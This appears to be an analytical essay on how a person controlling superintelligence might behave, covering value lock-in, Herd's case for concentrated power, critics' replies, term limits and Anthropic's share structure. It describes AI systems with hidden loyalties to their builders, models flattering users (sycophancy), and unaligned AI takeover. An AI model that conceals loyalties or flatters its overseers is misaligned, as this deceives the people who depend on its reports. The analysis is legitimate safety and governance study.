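The theories in the earlier sections don't predict how a person who controls superintelligence would act, because they explain conduct by what a ruler has to do to keep power and income. This person would have both whatever he did, so everyone else's fate would depend on what he wanted.

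Generosity would also be cheap. If AI made the world economy a hundred times as large, 1 per cent of it would equal everything the world produces today. A controller who cared only slightly about other people could make them all rich by giving away a small share of that output.

A person who controls superintelligence would probably need human supporters for a while before his AI could replace them, and this might be the most dangerous time. A general who expects machines to replace him in two years can't look forward to decades of rewards, so he has a reason to attempt a coup while he still commands troops. The controller would know this, and fear could drive him to repression as it does ordinary dictators.

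The controller would also have to be sure that the AI was loyal to him. Forethought warns that AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect, for instance to someone who helped build them. A capable, obedient AI would end the trade-off between loyalty and competence, but a controller who couldn't check its obedience would run the same risk of betrayal as a ruler with a brilliant minister.

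### Why such control could last

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person) would make it possible to build institutions that pursue a chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

Governments have fallen in the past for reasons such as invasion, the death of leaders, new technology that changes people's values, and rebellion. A rebellion can succeed because soldiers or police join it or stand aside, or because the rebels are strong enough to beat them. Replacing the soldiers and police with obedient AI would rule out the first kind, and a large enough advantage in force would rule out the second. An institution that already dominated the world would have no foreign enemies. It would also have the resources to watch everyone closely enough to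 stop them from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power.

The institution must also keep an accurate record of its goal. Suppose each stored copy of an instruction has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, and the institution follows the majority of its copies. The majority is wrong in about one case in 3,400 with three copies, one in 100,000 with five, and one in 80 million with nine. This works only if the errors are independent, so the copies need to be far enough apart that one earthquake can't destroy them all.

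It is harder to stop an AI's goals from changing as it learns. Finnveden and colleagues suggest restarting a copy in its original state whenever a difficult decision comes up, telling it only what it needs to know, and asking what it would do. Several copies could receive different briefings and then vote. They are less certain about this step, and about whether people can give an AI the intended goals at all, than about storage and defence. Leaving aside alien civilisations, they still think it more likely than not that people could build a society that stays stable for a trillion years.

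Even a controller who expected to die at 80 might want much of this stability. AI could speed up technological and political change so much that decades of upheaval happen in a single year. Staying in power for an ordinary lifetime might then require a government far more stable than any in history.

Lasting control doesn't imply worsening conduct. An AI that followed the wishes its controller had in his first year would keep policy the same, even if he became cruel or senile. If it followed his current wishes instead, policy could change whenever he changed his mind, however long he stayed in power. A controller who feared his own decline could have a copy of the AI that knew only his early wishes review his later orders.

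### The case that secure power would improve people

Herd (2026), in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), argues that competition for power corrupts people, while secure power would make most of them better. No ruler so far has been secure. Most monarchs risked death or torture for themselves and their families if they lost power, and people behave worse under that kind of threat.

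Herd also thinks that greed, ignorance and incompetence caused most of the suffering under past dictators, and that cruelty caused far less. In the Soviet region of Ryazan, for example, the party chief promised Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that production was crippled in later years. Russian nobles exploited their serfs because freeing them would have made the nobles poorer. (Herd says that everything he knows about this period came from asking AI models, so the example deserves little weight.) A person who controlled superintelligence would not need anyone's labour or land, and his AI would give him accurate information about things like livestock numbers.

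Herd thinks nearly everyone wishes other people more good than harm, so a little goodwill should be enough to make a controller generous when generosity requires almost no sacrifice. The controller would also have decades or centuries to think. Critics would call him a tyrant and a buffoon, and he would almost certainly ask his AI whether they had a point. Herd believes people grow when they face criticism while safe and with honest advisers. The early years might be rough, or just silly, with a weekly holiday in the ruler's honour, but Herd expects most controllers eventually to let others live as they like while keeping plenty of resources for their own projects.

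Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome under one such ruler at 90 to 99 per cent, and the chance of a truly horrible ruler at 1 to 10 per cent. He says that his uncertainty is large and that he found almost no other close analysis of the question. He would prefer that nobody build superintelligence until people understood it better. He claims that one person controlling superintelligence would be less dangerous than millions of people with AIs that can invent new weapons, and that a small cooperative group would probably be safer than one person.

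Herd's range for the risk of a horrible outcome includes both 1 and 10 per cent, and that difference can determine whether the gamble is worth taking. If a good outcome is worth 1 and a horrible one is ten times as bad as the good one is good, the gamble is worth about 0.9 at a 1 per cent risk and about −0.1 at 10 per cent.

Most of the evidence on whether security improves rulers' conduct suggests that it doesn't. Nyrup found that economies grew more slowly under less constrained autocrats, and autocrats seem to start more disputes as their hold on power tightens over their first decade in office. Leaders in Bendahan and colleagues' experiments made more selfish choices when they had more power. Franco's late reforms, however, fit Herd's theory better.

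Herd can reply that all these rulers could still lose power, and that money was scarce for them and for the people in the experiments. That is fair, but it rules out past rulers as evidence for his theory as well as against it, so no historical case supports him.

### What the critics say

Herd's essay grew out of a debate with the pseudonymous writer cousin_it, who expects terrible results if one person or a few people are in control. In cousin_it's view, how badly rulers treat people depends mostly on how much more power the rulers have than those people. King Leopold II was good to the Belgians and horrible to the Congolese at the same time, so his character can't explain the difference.

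Herd blames the profits from rubber. Leopold's case can't settle the argument, because he had more power in the Congo than in Belgium and also more to gain from abusing it. Cousin_it's other example is the early United States, which treated Native Americans terribly even though it didn't need their labour. But it wanted their land, whereas a controller might have all the land he could use.

But cousin_it doubts that abundance would protect anyone. A controller with resources to spare could create new beings that he liked better than us, or keep some people and discard the rest. A well-meaning one could impose his religion or ideology on everybody. And if several controllers were competing, those who spent least on ordinary people would tend to win. If two controllers' resources grew at the same rate, but one gave away 1 per cent of his every year, after a century he would have about 37 per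 cent as much as his rival. Herd thinks such a contest would soon settle into something stable, in which case the loss would be small.

A commenter on the essay summed up Herd's position as "the real dictatorship has never been tried". The commenter argued that people who hurt others for a small profit are bad even if they take no pleasure in it, and that removing the profit doesn't make them good. Herd answered that profit would no longer matter when a superintelligence could outproduce everyone.

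I think the disagreement depends on what would still be scarce.

A superintelligence could make food and houses plentiful, but it couldn't give two people the final say over the same law, or let a controller silence his critics while leaving them free to speak. A ruler who cares a thousand times more about himself than about a stranger will still feed a million strangers if he won't miss what he gives them, but he might refuse to let even one of them mock him.

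Another reader made much the same point about people today, who may be physically safe and still worry constantly about what others think of them. Herd agreed that this was a concern. He suggested that the easiest way to win approval is to treat people well. A ruler could instead have the AI make everyone admire him, he said, and this need not be very harmful in itself. But many people would consider being made to admire a ruler one of the worst things he could do to them.

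The best objection, to my mind, concerns Herd's use of time. He assumes that a ruler with centuries to think will sooner or later choose to become wiser. A reader replied that the ruler might first make some other request that puts an end to his doubts, such as changing his own mind so that he no longer wants to reflect. Let *a* be the yearly chance that he commits himself to serious reflection, and *b* the yearly chance that he does something irreversible that prevents it. Then:

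chance that he ever commits himself = *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

With *a* at 2 per cent and *b* at 1 per cent, the chance that the good choice comes first, if he makes either, is two in three. Ruling longer makes him more likely to make one of the choices, but doesn't change that chance. For it to reach even the bottom of Herd's range, the good choice would have to be nine times as likely each year as the bad one, and nobody knows the real ratio.

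The same reader compared the controller to a three-year-old who gets whatever he asks for and faces no difficulty he didn't ask for. Such a child probably wouldn't grow into a wise adult. It helps that a controller starts as an adult. But people often change because something in their lives has gone wrong, and he could have the AI fix or hide whatever went wrong in his.

### Whether the AI's advice would be honest

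Much of Herd's case depends on honest advice. Windows on Theory's *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025) takes the optimistic view that people can build AIs that follow the words and intent of their instructions and report faithfully on what they do and observe. But the essay argues that even such AIs would not guarantee good results.

Current models are known to tell users what they want to hear, a tendency called sycophancy. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to flatter people and endorse bad ideas. The company had trained it partly on users' approval of its answers.

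Myra Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models that year and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. In experiments with about 1,600 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated the flattering answers higher and trusted the model more. The participants were ordinary people having brief conversations, so the experiments can't show how years of flattery would affect a ruler.

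Herd accepts that today's models are highly sycophantic and that the next ones will be too. He expects the problem to shrink before AI can take over the world, because an AI that outwits everyone has to be able to tell truth from fantasy. This is a good reason to expect a superintelligence to know the truth, but a weaker reason to expect it to tell the person who controls it. Most of Peng Dehuai's colleagues at Lushan in 1959 presumably knew a good deal about the harvest, but they didn't support him when he criticized the Great Leap Forward to Mao.

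A controller could also tell the AI to flatter him. Herd thinks the controller would remember giving that order, whereas people don't notice ordinary self-deception. Herd also thinks someone strong enough to seize power would see asking for flattery as weakness. He is less confident in a footnote, where he writes that leaders tend to collect flatterers and avoid people who raise painful subjects, and that this would lead them to tell their AI to flatter them too. Cousin_it thinks rulers would never accept an AI that argued with them, and cites the American government's demand that Anthropic's AI not restrict the government.

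If a controller judges advice as Cheng's participants did, and each year tries two versions of his AI and keeps the one that seems wiser, he could end up with one that flatters him without ever having asked for it.

The ruler could also ask AI for the truth on some subjects and flattery on others. He would want the truth about a conspiracy or a failing reactor, because mistakes there could hurt him. If his subjects couldn't remove him, wrongly believing that they love him would do him no harm. Honest advice from AI would then solve the part of the dictator's dilemma that threatens him, but not the part that harms everyone else.

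### Who would end up in control

Herd's estimate concerns the people most likely to gain control, and Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, has pointed out that people who seize power are not typical. Ambitious and ruthless people are more likely to try. Suppose 1 per cent of people would make terrible controllers (Herd's guess is that fewer than 1 per cent of people are that malevolent), and that each of them is *k* times as likely as anybody else to gain control. Then:

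share of controllers who are terrible = 0.01*k* ÷ (0.01*k* + 0.99)

The share reaches 10 per cent, the top of Herd's range, when *k* is 11, and 23 per cent when *k* is 30. No study in this field measures *k*, and it surely depends on how people gain control. A coup favours people willing to break the law, while an appointment by colleagues or voters filters out some of them.

Scrupulous people may also decline a chance to take over. Herd thinks an AI could persuade them that refusing would lead to something worse. Unscrupulous people would find the same argument even more convincing.

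Davidson raised this point when comparing a human takeover with a takeover by unaligned AI, a system with goals that nobody intended. According to the forum comment *A question I was thinking about the other evening*, unaligned AI would probably kill everyone, but the future would probably be nice if it didn't. Human controllers seem much less likely to kill everybody else, in this view, but powerful people are too often comfortable in a world where only the king lives in paradise. The comment adds that uprisings might become impossible whoever controlled the AI.

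Research on rulers gives some idea of how badly people treat others when little restrains them, with examples ranging from Lee Kuan Yew to Pol Pot, but it offers no evidence about what an AI would want. The effects of tenure are also far too small to decide whether human or AI control would be better, since a slow loss of freedom of assembly matters little compared with a real chance of extinction.

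### Limits on a controller

With a term limit, a controller's opponents would still know when to act together, but they would have no means of enforcing the limit if the soldiers were machines that obeyed him.

The AI might have to enforce the term limit. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that groups who distrust each other could design AI systems around a compromise and give those systems the power to uphold it. They also describe institutions that resist all changes except those made through a few approved processes, such as a democratic vote. An AI could likewise obey whoever holds an office instead of a named person, and stop obeying that officeholder when the term ends. People would have to build this in before anyone had full control. Afterwards, anyone able to retrain the AI could remove the limit without needing a referendum, a favourable court ruling or a two-thirds vote in parliament.

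Fixed terms would also put more people in the job. Suppose each controller has a 5 per cent chance of being terrible, nobody changes in office, and every terrible controller tries to stay for good. A single permanent controller then carries a 5 per cent risk of lasting disaster. With eight-year terms, twelve people would hold the job in about a century, and the chance that at least one was terrible would be 46 per cent. To bring the risk of lasting disaster down to 5 per cent, the term limit would have to stop more than about 91 per cent of attempts to break it. In Ginsburg and colleagues' data, leaders who tried to overstay failed only about 20 per cent of the time. Fixed terms look better if people get worse in power, but they would have to be far more reliable than constitutional term limits have been.

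Shared control looks safer under the same kind of calculation. If five people decide by majority and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of being terrible, the chance that three or more are terrible is about 0.9 per cent. The real figure would be higher, because people who choose each other tend to be alike. The group may also shrink, as juntas often have, and a member who secretly gained the AI's loyalty could quickly remove the others.

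If control lapses unless an outside body regularly votes to extend it, the body can end it by doing nothing. This is an advantage over a power to dismiss, which requires people to organise and act. But the controller could threaten the voters or have his AI watch them, so the AI would have to protect them from him even if he ordered it to stop.

### Anthropic's founders and its trust

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude AI models, already uses shared control, renewal and different rules about when control ends. Its *Form S-1* (2026), filed in October before it sold shares to the public, describes two special shares. One goes to a company owned by seven co-founders and carries 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote. The other lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, elect most of the directors. Anthropic (2026) announced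 that the sale closed on 20 November.

The founders' control has no fixed end date. Their share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Any four of them can decide how to cast the share's vote (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If they can't agree, the share follows the public shareholders' vote.

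The rule limits the founders' control mainly because people retire and die. If each founder had a 3 per cent chance of leaving every year, the share would last about 36 years on average. If the founders didn't age and left only by dying, at the same rate as ordinary 45-year-olds, it would last about 360 years.

The share held by Anthropic's trust has no expiry date, but its trustees serve one-year terms. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trust elects four of the seven directors, and the founders' share is enough to decide the other three. The existing trustees make the appointments and can reappoint each other any number of times. Yearly terms let them drop a colleague who performs badly, but trustees who agree with each other could stay for decades.

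The trust has no expiry date, but others may still be able to overrule it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders run the company indefinitely and override the trust together with employees. He thinks the trust will run the company once enough founders leave. Before the sale, a large enough majority of investors could also dissolve the trust, according to a legal paper that Fortune (2026) described. Loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found no such power in the company's charter at the time and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which is not public.

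Outsiders can enforce these rules for now. The trust operates under Delaware law, and both the company and groups of its stockholders can enforce the trust's terms, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). A judge can order a company to seat a director because the state is stronger than the company, but a person who controls a superintelligence could ignore the order.
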